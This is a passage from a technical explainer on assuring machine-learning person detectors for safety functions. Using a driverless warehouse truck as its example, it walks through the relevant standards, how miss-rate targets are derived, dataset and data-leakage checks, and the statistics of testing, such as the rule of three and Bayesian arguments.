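| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 | Published late 2024 | Permits AI in safety-related vehicle systems, with evidence on the operating domain, the data and behaviour in real conditions |
| Rail | Amendment to EN 50716 | Draft, April 2026 | Where a function has a SIL, would require the software of the model and of the training algorithm to meet the relevant parts of the standard |
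| Aviation | EASA concept paper and proposed specifications | March 2024 and November 2025 | The concept paper covers AI that assists people or works with them, and calls for assurance of the learning process |
| Aviation | ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in 2025 | Would set a development process for aviation products that use machine learning, starting with models trained before use |
| Machinery | B11.TR10 | Published 2020 | Gives guidance on AI in machinery safety, without binding requirements |
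| Medical devices | ISO TS 24971-2 | Published 17 June 2026 | Guides manufacturers in managing the risks of machine learning under ISO 14971 |
| Nuclear | Joint paper by three regulators | Published September 2024 | Sets out principles that take account of the consequences of an AI failure, without approving any particular use |

The truck's developers could borrow ideas from most of these documents, as they could from ISO 21448, but only the machinery guidance covers equipment like theirs. Legal duties may also apply, regardless of what the standards permit.

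### Has permission outrun the evidence?

Cautious engineers worry that standards bodies are starting to allow machine learning before anyone knows how well the new methods work. They worry because IEC bases SIL claims for software on industrial experience instead of measured failure rates. That experience comes from decades of writing and reviewing conventional programs, and engineers have used trained detectors in safety functions much less. If TS 22440 only added a list of methods for class II, a developer might complete the list and claim SIL 2 without good reason to believe that the detector misses people rarely enough.

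The 2019 draft of UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles, acknowledged a similar danger. Its preface warned that conformance would not guarantee a safe vehicle. The standard was meant to let assessors check consistently how thorough a safety argument is, which is a more modest aim than proving a failure rate.

Supporters of AI in safety functions reply that banning it can also lead to injuries. TR 5469 gives the prospect of new ways to reduce risk as its reason for considering AI. On the truck, a laser scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane near the floor may miss a worker who leans into the aisle from a raised platform, but a camera detector might detect them. Suppose a warehouse fleet injures two people a decade in this way, and the detector would prevent nine in ten of these injuries. Even without a SIL, it would cut the expected number from 2 to 0.2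 a decade, provided that its false alarms do not cause other injuries and the warehouse does not raise the speed limit because of it.

This is a strong argument for adding the detector to the scanner, but it does not justify replacing the scanner. If a truck met 5 people an hour for 8,000 hours a year, a detector that missed one in ten would fail to respond 4,000 times a year. Most of those people would probably step aside, but no assessor should accept a safety function that relies on them doing so. AI is therefore much easier to justify at level C than at level A1, where the developers need evidence of the detector's own miss rate. Neither TR 5469 nor the drafts of IEC 61508 can supply that evidence.

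## How good must the model be?

Before the truck's developers can collect evidence of a miss rate, they need to know what miss rate would be low enough. To work this out, they start with a hazard analysis, which leads to a safety goal. They then state the conditions in which the goal applies and set requirements for the whole stopping function and for the detector within it.

### From the hazard to a safety goal

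In the first hazard analysis, the developers leave the detector out and find that the truck could run into someone in the aisle. Once they have chosen a detector, they return to the analysis and ask how its errors could lead to such a collision. The IET guide lists guidewords to prompt these questions. For the stop command, "none" could mean that the truck never brakes for a person, "too late" that it brakes when the person is already too close, and "as well as" that it also brakes for shadows.

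The guide adds types of failure specific to AI, including inaccurate predictions, unequal performance for different people, and distribution shift (such as data drift), where the inputs in use differ from the development data. For example, a model trained only on people from one ethnic group may fail to detect people from other groups. Safety engineers may not think of these failures, so the IET suggests inviting a data scientist to the analysis.

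The analysis produces a top-level requirement, or safety goal. In this case, the truck must stop before reaching a person in its path, and its rate of dangerous failures must not exceed a stated limit. The IET warns developers not to write such requirements around the data they already have. A team with 50,000 pictures from the day shift may be tempted to specify a truck for daytime use only, even though the warehouse also runs at night.

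### Stating the operating domain

A miss rate is of little use unless the developers specify the conditions in which it applies. "Normal warehouse lighting" is too vague, because two engineers could disagree about whether a dim aisle counts. The truck's developers might instead specify at least 100 lux at floor level, a list of postures and clothing, and at least half of the person's body in view. They also need to specify properties of the images, such as resolution, frame rate and camera height. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by BSI, calls the real-world conditions the semantic input space and the properties of the images the syntactic input space.

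The developers must also estimate how often each condition occurs. If the detector misses one crouching person in a hundred, the danger depends on whether people crouch in front of trucks every day or once a year. Pai (2025) attributes many failures on unusual images to a poorly defined domain, so he argues in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the domain should also include abnormal and extreme inputs.

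If a detector meets its requirements in only part of the domain, ISO/PAS 8800 requires its developers to report this to the team responsible for the whole system, so that the team can compensate for the weakness.

### The truck's target

Suppose the safety goal allows one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper edge of SIL 2, and the truck finds one person in its path every hour. Suppose also that every miss counts as dangerous, although some people would step aside. In a million hours the truck has a million encounters, and it may fail in only one of them:

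maximum miss rate per encounter = permitted failures per hour ÷ encounters per hour = 0.000001 ÷ 1 = one in a million

That limit covers the whole stopping function. If the developers expect the camera, computer and brakes to account for 40% of the permitted failures, the detector may miss at most six people in ten million encounters. An independent safeguard could take over part of the job, which would allow the detector a higher miss rate.

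If five people an hour are in the truck's path, the limit for the whole function falls to one in five million, so a manager should ask who counted the encounters and in which warehouse.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong target

Developers usually report a detector's average score on a set of test images. Suppose the set contains 10,000 images of people, 100 of whom are crouching. A detector that finds everyone except the crouching people scores 99%. Another detector misses 2% of images, scattered across all postures, and scores 98%. The second detector may well be safer despite its lower score. The truck gets another image of the same person a fraction of a second later, so the second detector has another chance to find someone it missed, whereas the first would probably miss a crouching person again.

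The score also depends on the mix of images. If the developers add 10,000 easy pictures to the set, the average rises even though the model has not changed. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 treats accuracy as a way to manage training and says it is not generally enough to ensure safety. A single metric leaves out information, possibly about the people most at risk.

The developers can avoid this problem by dividing the permitted failures among different conditions. If 1% of the people in the truck's path are crouching, and the developers assign half of the permitted failures to those encounters, the detector may miss at most one crouching person in 20,000. The developers can set similar limits for dim aisles and for people carrying boxes.

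A good result in one condition does not carry over to another. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) studied detectors that find cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They conclude that a detector that meets a performance target at short range or in clear weather must be tested separately at long range or in rain to show that it meets the target there.

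### From single images to encounters

Suppose the truck's detector misses a person in 2% of single images. It has one second to detect a person standing 5 metres ahead, which gives it ten chances at ten images a second. If one detection is enough to trigger the brakes, the truck fails only when the detector misses the person in all ten images.

If the errors were independent, like throws of a die, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 0.02 to the tenth power, or about one in 100 million billion. At one encounter an hour, the truck would fail less than once in the age of the universe. If the errors were fully correlated, so that a miss in one image meant a miss in all ten, the chance would be 2%, and the truck would fail about once every 50 hours, 20,000 times the permitted rate.

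Real errors lie between these extremes. Some causes change from image to image, such as sensor noise or an arm that briefly hides the person's face, while others last for the whole encounter. Dark overalls stay dark in all ten images, and a person who is crouching in the first is probably still crouching in the last. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated driving, gives the example of an oncoming car whose reflective surface confuses the sensor in every frame.

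A few situations in which the detector fails repeatedly can account for most of the overall miss rate. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a person in dark overalls at the dim end of an aisle, and the detector misses 95% of the images in such encounters. It will miss all ten images in about 60% of them, so these encounters alone produce a miss rate of about 6 in 10,000, or 600 times the limit. The average miss rate for single images could still be 2%. To meet the target with this detector, the warehouse would have to make such encounters rarer than one in 600,000.

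*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar result from simulated driving. The length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

Some developers therefore limit how many times in a row the detector may miss an object. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which the car's tracking software loses a stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Such a limit helps the engineers who design the detector, but the truck's requirement should still be set per encounter. The detector must report the person in time for the truck to stop in all but the permitted share of encounters.

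### A worked derivation from aviation

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, derives a requirement for single images from a safety objective for an aircraft. His example is a system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Pilots still look out for the signs, so in the safety assessment a failed alert counts as minor and may occur once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system, assumes two signs per four-hour flight, and calculates a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

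The aircraft's speed and braking, the pilot's reaction time and the detection distance leave room for 12 images. The system confirms a sign when the model detects it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the model misses 7 or more. Pai treats each image as an independent trial with the same probability *p* of a miss, which gives a binomial formula:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12−*i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12

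The result stays within the limit if the miss rate *p* is at most about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, so the model must detect the sign in at least 90% of images. If the system needed 7 detections out of 12, the highest acceptable miss rate would fall to about 0.087. If it needed only 5, the highest acceptable rate would rise to about 0.177.

Pai acknowledges that successive images of a sign are not independent. He defends assuming independence because he uses it only to set requirements, and says developers must verify the finished system on correlated images. This matters because a detector that finds nine out of ten signs in every image, and the tenth in none, also misses 10% of images, but it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. The limit on missed signs, which Pai also lists as a requirement, protects the crew. Developers can use the 10% figure as an early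 check on the model, although he calculates that even this check would take at least 26,393 independent samples with the margin he chose.

### BSI's stop-sign example

Hawkins derives requirements for a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Single sign | No more than a permitted probability of missing it, given how many signs the car expects to meet |
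| Detection | Correct in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres |
| False detection | None where there is no sign, in more than 99% of frames (the apparent meaning) |
| Position | Within 1.2 metres of the sign's true position |
| Model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Conditions | The same score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign |

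The 80 metres come from the car's top speed and its worst braking on a poor road. The 95% comes from the frame rate and the number of detections the car needs before it acts. But a car that detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth could also score 95%, so the developers still need the limit for a single sign. Hawkins gives no value for the permitted number of missed signs, so readers cannot check whether 95% is strict enough.

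This gap reflects a wider difficulty in turning the acceptable risk for a vehicle into measurable requirements for its components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done. According to that paper, nobody has yet done it for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists weaknesses found in operation among the inputs developers use to derive requirements, so requirements can also change after release.

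Mean average precision combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how closely it locates them. A single score is convenient for comparing models, but a model that misses signs could still score well if it makes very few false detections. Hawkins recognises that developers must show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three requirements above it. For the truck, keeping separate limits for misses and false alarms would be simpler.

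Requirements also need careful wording. In the original, the model "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists. Read literally, this allows false detections in 98% of frames. Someone outside the development team should read the requirements before anyone tests against them.

### False alarms

A truck that stops for shadows delays work in the warehouse, so the staff may switch the detector off. If they drive without it for one hour in a hundred, the truck fails to respond to one person in a hundred, however rarely the detector misses people when it is on. That is 10,000 times the permitted rate.

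The developers therefore need a limit on false alarms, and they should count stops instead of images. One shadow may cause false detections in 20 consecutive images but only one stop. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts false alarms as events per minute of driving for this reason. If one unnecessary stop per eight-hour shift is acceptable, the detector may cause only one such stop in 288,000 images. False detections in 1% of those images would cause 2,880 stops if each one triggered the brakes.

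The truck could wait until it detects a person in three out of ten images before braking, which would filter out many brief false detections. But in the hard encounters at the dim end of the aisle, where the detector misses 95% of images, this rule would raise the chance of failure from 60% to 99%. Patel and Jung found a similar tradeoff when they rejected uncertain lidar detections to limit false ones. Some thresholds that met the limit on false detections in a new condition also rejected most of the correct ones.

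Some false alarms come from the rule that acts on the model's output, so a better model would not prevent them. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) placed simulated stationary robots in recordings of real pedestrians. One stopping rule considered only how far a person was to the side of the robot and ignored how far ahead they were. Even when given the pedestrians' annotated positions instead of a detector's estimates, the rule kept the robots stopped unnecessarily for 22% to 52% of the time, though it missed no dangers.

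They then used positions estimated from camera images. The results below are for one street scene and a safety distance of half a metre.

| Stopping rule | Time stopped unnecessarily | Dangerous moments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways distance only | 20.6% | 13.0% |
| Full distance | 1.1% | 40.6% |
| Full distance with a margin for uncertainty | 11.7% | 15.1% |

These figures are weak evidence of how a warehouse truck would perform, because the camera looked down from a height and the detector found only 43% of the pedestrians. They do show how much the stopping rule can change the results with the same detector. If a supplier quotes a low miss rate, a manager should ask for the rate of unnecessary stops at the same settings.

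### Is "as good as a human" good enough?

People often propose a human driver as the benchmark. In BSI's example, the model must be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. Hawkins reports that the chosen model met its required score up to a haze setting of 0.5. Comparing that result with a human driver would also require measuring how well people recognise signs through the same haze.

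Comparing the detector with a human driver is appealing because most managers have a better sense of a careful driver than of a failure rate of one in a million, and the truck may well replace a driver. Suppose an attentive driver overlooks one person in 100,000. A detector that did equally well would miss people ten times as often as the truck's limit allows, but a supporter could reply that the warehouse accepted this risk from drivers for years. If the detector missed half as many people as the driver, rejecting it would leave people in more danger.

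That argument works only if a human driver is the real alternative. TR 5469 ties tolerable risk to the state of the art, which for driverless trucks includes laser scanners. The comparison also has to count the accidents the driver prevented, as Fowler argues about self-driving cars.

A driver and a detector with the same average error rate can also make different mistakes. A tired driver might overlook anyone, while the detector might miss the same wheelchair user every day. The IET cautions that expecting a model to behave like a person is itself a risk, because the model has only its training data and lacks the general knowledge people use in unfamiliar situations.

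A narrower comparison avoids some of these problems. Pai cites research that bases requirements on image changes that do not affect human vision. The truck's developers could darken pictures of crouching workers step by step, find the point at which people start to miss the workers, and require the detector to do at least as well as people up to that point. This would give them a sensible minimum for each condition, but they would still need the limit of one in a million to decide whether the truck can operate around people.

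## What must be shown about the data and the training?

The truck's developers now have a limit on missed encounters, but they cannot write code that meets it. They influence the detector mainly through its training images, which partly take the place of a specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that a model cannot learn what is missing from the data and may learn the rest imperfectly.

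*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards treating datasets as safety-critical, like software code. For the truck, this means that one person writes requirements for the images, another reviews the images against them, and the team records which version of the dataset it used to train each model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends linking every training item to its source, collection conditions, later alterations, labelling procedure and version. If version 3 of the detector misses people that version 2 found, an investigator can check whether someone relabelled images in between.

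ISO/PAS 8800 also requires links between safety requirements and data. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, these links must run in both directions. For example, the limit on how many crouching people the system may miss leads to a requirement for images of crouching people, and a reviewer looking at those images can find the limit that made them necessary. This restores some of the traceability that developers lose when a system learns from data instead of following written rules. However, the links trace the requirement only as far as the images. According to TR 5469, even a well-designed dataset does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

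No standard specifies how many training images are enough. One of the examples in TR 5469 is a driverless warehouse truck whose cameras and neural network trigger a protective stop, much like the truck here. TR 5469 lists the number of training images as a question for the developers but gives no figure. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) states in its introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements.

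### Four properties of a dataset

In his worked example for BSI, Hawkins sets requirements for four properties of the data. The table applies them to the truck.

| Property | Requirement for the truck | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those the truck's camera will record in this kind of warehouse | Compare the camera's height, lens and resolution; remove scenes the truck will never meet |
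| Label accuracy | A box encloses every person, including any hidden part of the body | Have two people label each image separately and a third relabel a sample |
| Balance | Each posture and type of clothing has enough images, however rare it is at work | Count the images in each group |
| Completeness | Images cover the combinations of conditions in the operating domain | Count the images for each combination |

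A dataset can pass such checks without being good enough. Hawkins uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of traffic sign, collected in Germany for a car that will drive in Britain. The developers make the data more relevant by removing signs that do not exist on British roads, but this cannot reveal British signs that Germany lacks. They improve the balance by merging several rare wildlife warnings into one class, which makes the counts more even without adding a picture of any rare sign. If the truck's developers merged "kneeling" with "crouching", the counts in their table would also become more even, but the detector might still miss people who kneel.

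Label accuracy matters most in the test data. If the labellers overlook a crouching person, the test will score a detector that misses the person as correct and one that finds them as raising a false alarm. In an example in TR 5469, two people label each image independently and a third labels 10% of the images again. If the first two each overlooked 2% of people at random, both would overlook the same person only once in 2,500. In practice, the rate is likely to be higher because both are likely to overlook people who are hard to see, such as a dark figure at the end of a dim aisle.

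### Counting combinations

Suppose the developers describe each scene by five conditions: lighting, posture, clothing, distance and how much of the person is hidden. If each condition has four values, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. A sixth condition with four values would raise the number to 4,096.

Hawkins requires images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. His list gives 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if every combination is required for each of the 43 signs. Some combinations are impossible, but the dataset has only 52,000 images, and most of them probably show ordinary weather.

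Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of each other condition. Five conditions form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 combinations to cover. One scene covers 10 of them, and 16 carefully chosen scenes cover all 160.

Pairwise coverage needs fewer scenes, but it can miss the dangerous encounter in this warehouse, which involves a crouching person, dark overalls and dim light together. It guarantees that every two of these appear together in some scene, but not that all three do. The three conditions have 64 possible combinations, and 16 scenes can include at most a quarter of them. Three-way coverage, which includes every combination of three conditions, takes at least 64 scenes. Guidance reproduced in TR 5469 suggests pairwise coverage for requirements of medium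 strictness, and stricter coverage, such as three-way, where the risk calls for it.

Developers should also manually add any combination that the hazard analysis or a trial has shown to be dangerous. They then need many different examples of each important scene, because one photograph of one worker gives little information about other workers.

### Keeping test data apart

Test images are supposed to show how the detector handles people who were not in its training data. Data leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training, which makes the test score too high.

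Video makes leakage easy. At ten images a second, a worker who stays in view for 20 seconds appears in 200 nearly identical images. If a program randomly assigns 80% of the images to training and the rest to testing, about 160 of these 200 go into training and 40 into testing. The detector can then score well on this worker even if it cannot find workers who were not in its training images. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) points out the same problem with the common practice of assigning every tenth frame to one set.

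The remedy is to assign each recording entirely to either the training set or the test set. For the truck, this may not be enough, because the same person may wear the same jacket in the same aisle the next day. Splitting by person and aisle is better, and testing in a warehouse that contributed no training data is better still.

*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) checks whether an existing split between training and test data leaks by copying test images into the training set and measuring how much the score rises. Adding leakage of 10% to 20% raised the score sharply when the split was clean, but the score never rose by more than 5% when the split already leaked. A small rise is therefore a warning sign, although a detector that was already nearly perfect would also have little room to improve. The evidence comes from one set of driving images.

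Companies do not reliably look for data leakage. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), Babu, Pandey and colleagues interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker. The engineers usually noticed leakage because results looked suspicious, and seldom through a tool. Machine-learning engineers thought of it as a mistake in splitting data, while designers and verification engineers thought about whether the data were representative. Whichever view a team takes, a manager can ask who chose the split and whether they divided the data by image, recording, person or site.

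Developers can also make a test set less reliable by using it repeatedly. If they train 50 candidate models and pick the one with the best test score, part of that model's lead may be due to luck. The IET guide mentions using test results to fine-tune a model, but once developers do this, the test images become development data. Hawkins therefore uses one set to choose between candidates and a separate set, made by people outside the development team, for the final verification.

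### Rare events and synthetic images

In the earlier example, one encounter in 1,000 involved a person in dark overalls at the dim end of an aisle. At one encounter an hour, a truck would need about 1,000 hours to record one such case and 2 million hours to record 2,000. Volunteers could stage this scene in an afternoon, but staging a fall from a platform in front of a moving truck would be too dangerous.

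Developers can also lose rare cases they already have, because some routinely delete unusual data to make training smoother. The IET warns that this can remove cases at the edge of normal operation. *Towards Safe World Models* gives a half-hidden pedestrian as an example of unusual data that developers should keep.

Synthetic images, made by simulation or generative AI, can fill some gaps. A simulator sets the exact position of each person, so it makes no labelling mistakes. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, training on a mixture of half real and half synthetic images of vehicles gave better results than training on real images alone. But developers have to know about a gap before they can fill it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that generating synthetic data starts from the existing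 dataset. If nobody has thought of workers sitting on the floor, the simulated images will not include them.

A realistic appearance is not enough to show that simulated images can substitute for real ones. TR 5469 lists human observers' inability to tell the two apart as possible evidence, but a detector may respond to differences that people do not notice. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) calls for checks that generated scenes obey physics and keep their correct labels. For example, artificial glare might completely hide a worker in an image that is still labelled as showing a visible person.

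Developers can measure the benefit of synthetic training images by training one detector with them and one without, then comparing the detectors' misses on the same real test images. To use synthetic images as test evidence, they need to compare the detector's results on matching real and simulated scenes. They might photograph 200 staged scenes, simulate the same 200, and run the detector on both. If it misses 12 people in the photographs and 3 in the simulations, the simulated scenes are too easy. Matching totals would not be enough if the detector missed different people in the two sets.

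### Failure analysis of the training process

Engineers have long used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to list how each part of a machine could fail and what would happen as a result. Process FMEA does the same for the steps of making something. Clause 11.5.3 of TR 5469 applies process FMEA to training, to find and remove sources of bias and limitation before the model is used. The clause is only a few sentences long and has no worked example, but an analysis for the truck might begin like this.

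| Step | Possible failure | Effect on the truck | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | Photographers work only day shifts | Misses people under night lighting | Count images by light level |
| Labelling | Labellers skip half-hidden people | Detector learns to ignore them | Compare two labellers' work |
| Splitting | One recording falls into both sets | Test score is too high | Split by person and aisle; search for near-duplicates |
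| Training | A random starting point produces a weaker model | Misses a group that the last version found | Train several times and compare results by condition |
| Choosing a model | Developers pick the best average score | Misses crouching people | Set a minimum for each condition |
| Converting the model | Rounding its numbers lowers some scores | Drops detections near the threshold | Repeat the tests on the truck's computer |

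The last three failures could occur even with perfect data. They also involve software tools that never run on the truck, which is why *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes safety work as shifting its focus from the implementation to data and tooling. The people who label the images should take part in the analysis because they know which instructions are unclear and which images they rush.

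### Why the model stops learning before use

In offline learning, developers collect data, train a model and test it before release. In online learning, the model changes while the equipment is working. The IET considers online learning inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards wherever it can affect safety, because those standards require an impact assessment and fresh verification and validation for every change before the system returns to service.

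If the truck's detector learned from each shift, Monday's test results might not apply to Tuesday's model. A fleet of 50 trucks working in different aisles would soon have 50 different models, all untested. Training on common scenes could also weaken the detector's response to rare ones.

Online learning keeps a model current as the warehouse changes, but developers can get most of this benefit by retraining offline. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel" in which a company collects suspected mistakes from vehicles in use, has people correct the labels, retrains the model and releases it again. The truck's developers can do the same if they treat every new model as a modification and test it fully. This is slower than online learning, so the warehouse may need to reduce the truck's speed or close an aisle while it waits for the new model.

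### Bought-in and pretrained models

Many developers start with a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own images. Hawkins starts with a network from an autonomous truck and argues that the two vehicles meet similar scenes, but he does not report measuring the similarity. The largest pretrained models, often called foundation models, learn from huge collections of data gathered from the web. If the supplier does not disclose the collection, the buyer cannot check its relevance, labels, balance or completeness.

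Tests on new, private images can replace part of that inspection. Published benchmarks are much weaker evidence. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examined seven popular datasets and found that every one had some of the same images in its training and test sets. Images from every benchmark it studied also appeared in the collections used for pretraining. A model may therefore score well partly because it has already learned from the test images. The truck's buyer can avoid this by photographing people in its own warehouse and never giving the pictures to the supplier.

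The buyer should test the finished detector, because fine-tuning changes the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* cites evidence that fine-tuning can make it harder to detect unfamiliar inputs, so a supplier's results for the original model do not apply to the fine-tuned one. The IET also advises checking that third-party models and data are suitable, genuine and free of tampering. A contract can require a description of the data sources, a fixed version of the model and notice of any change. Without a fixed version, a supplier's routine update would change the model while it is in use, as online learning does.

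None of this shows what the model will do in untested conditions. Inspecting the data might have revealed that it contained no wheelchair users. A buyer who does not know this may never think to include one in a test. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* also warns that good results on ordinary tasks cannot rule out hidden triggers planted in the model. A supplier's reputation and long list of customers do not resolve either problem.

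In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture that they hope will make large models safer. It is based on the transformer, a type of neural network that weighs how the parts of its input relate to one another. Separate branches process the camera and lidar data and feed a shared representation, so one sensor can compensate if the other fails. The design can also use existing pretrained models of images and language.

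This design does not remove the need for evidence about the training data. Kirchner and colleagues' short concept paper has no test results and leaves the proof that the branches are independent to future work. In the implementation they outline, the lidar data are converted into an image that passes through the same transformer as the camera image. If that transformer learned too little about crouching people, the system could miss a crouching person even when both sensors detected them.

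If a supplier will not disclose the data used to train its model, the truck's developers would struggle to justify using the model at level A1, though they might still use it at level C alongside the laser scanner.

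## How is a trained model tested, and when is that enough?

The most direct way to test the truck's stopping function is to let the truck meet people and count how often it fails to respond. The safety goal is at most one failure per million encounters. Even if the truck responds every time during the trial, the developers need to know how many encounters are enough to be confident that it meets this goal.

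### The rule of three

If the truck has a chance *p* of missing a person in each encounter, and encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were one in a hundred, the truck would get through 100 encounters without a miss about 37% of the time, so a clean record of that length would prove little. Its chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss would be just under 5%. After 299 encounters without a miss, the developers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than one in a hundred, because a truck with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record.

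To find the number of encounters for any other miss rate, they set the chance of a clean record at 5% and solve for *n*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For a miss rate of one in a million, it gives three million encounters. The truck finds one person in its path every hour, so the trial would take three million hours, or about 342 years for one truck running day and night. The detector alone, which may miss only six people in ten million encounters, would need five million encounters.

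A single miss during the trial raises the number of encounters required from 3 million to about 4.7 million. The trial is also hard to pass. A truck that misses exactly one person in a million has a 5% chance of completing 3 million encounters without a miss, and even a truck that misses one in 10 million would fail about one time in four.

Safety engineers have known about this limit for decades. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish failure rates as low as aircraft need. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 342,000 years of testing without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that an observer who starts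 with no strong opinion about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of surviving another 1,000.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) addresses the same problem for self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade magazine's account of the study, developers would have to drive the cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate is close to the American average, which RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts at roughly one per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles.

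### Shortening the trial

The rule of three doesn't use anything the developers knew before the trial. A Bayesian argument expresses that knowledge as probabilities and updates them with the results. Suppose reviews and earlier tests lead the truck's developers to think there is a 90% chance that the truck misses one person in 10 million and a 10% chance that it has a serious weakness and misses one in 100,000. They then run 300,000 encounters without a miss. A truck with the weakness would have only a 5% chance of this result, compared with 97% for a good one, so the probability of the weakness falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The developers can be confident after a tenth of the encounters that the rule of three required.

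But the saving depends on the starting assumptions. Suppose the 10% chance had been assigned to a truck that misses two people in a million, twice the limit. That truck would have had a 55% chance of the same clean record, so its probability would fall only from 10% to about 6%. A manager who hears a Bayesian argument should ask whether the developers considered trucks that are only slightly too dangerous. The manager should also ask where the 90% came from, because there are few records of similar detectors to base it on.

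A fleet can collect encounters faster. If 100 trucks each run 8,000 hours a year, they will meet three million people in less than four years. This assumes that the trucks all use the same model and that their encounters are independent. If all 100 trucks work in one warehouse with the same 200 staff, a clean record mainly shows that the detector can find those 200 people. It is weak evidence that the detector would find a new employee who uses a wheelchair.

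A fleet trial also exposes people to trucks that nobody has yet shown to be safe. The developers can avoid this by letting a laser scanner stop the trucks while the detector runs in the background and records what it would have done. Reviewers then have to find what the detector missed. If they check only the times when the scanner stopped a truck, they will overlook anyone whom both systems missed, such as a worker leaning from a platform. Reviewing a random sample of the recordings would catch some of these cases.

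Kalra and Paddock calculated that road testing would take carmakers tens and sometimes hundreds of years, even with fleets. In 2016, Paddock told GlobalSpec, a trade site, that the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Fleets have grown a good deal since. Kalra and Paddock also called for other methods to supplement road tests, including simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies.

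In simulation, three million encounters with ten images each would take three and a half days on a computer that processes 100 images a second. However, the result applies to the real warehouse only if the simulator is accurate enough. Suppose the developers compare the detector's responses to 200 matched pairs of real and simulated scenes and find no disagreement. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident only that the responses disagree in no more than 1.5% of scenes, which is 15,000 times the miss rate they want to demonstrate. A simulated trial with no misses therefore cannot support a claim of one in a million unless the developers have other strong reasons to trust the simulator.

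### What makes a count invalid

A fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its failure rate depends on which inputs it meets. Pai expresses this by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ 1(*x*) × P(*x*), summed over all inputs *x*

Here P(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x* in use, and 1(*x*) is 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 otherwise. The warehouse determines P(*x*), and the model determines 1(*x*).

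For example, suppose the detector misses one in 20,000 crouching people but never misses anyone else. In a warehouse where 1% of the people in the truck's path are crouching, it misses one person in two million. In a warehouse where staff restock the lowest shelves all day and 10% are crouching, it misses one in 200,000. Three million encounters without a miss in the first warehouse would not show that the truck is acceptable in the second. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 says more generally that developers can calculate a confidence interval for the error rate only if they assume the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in use.

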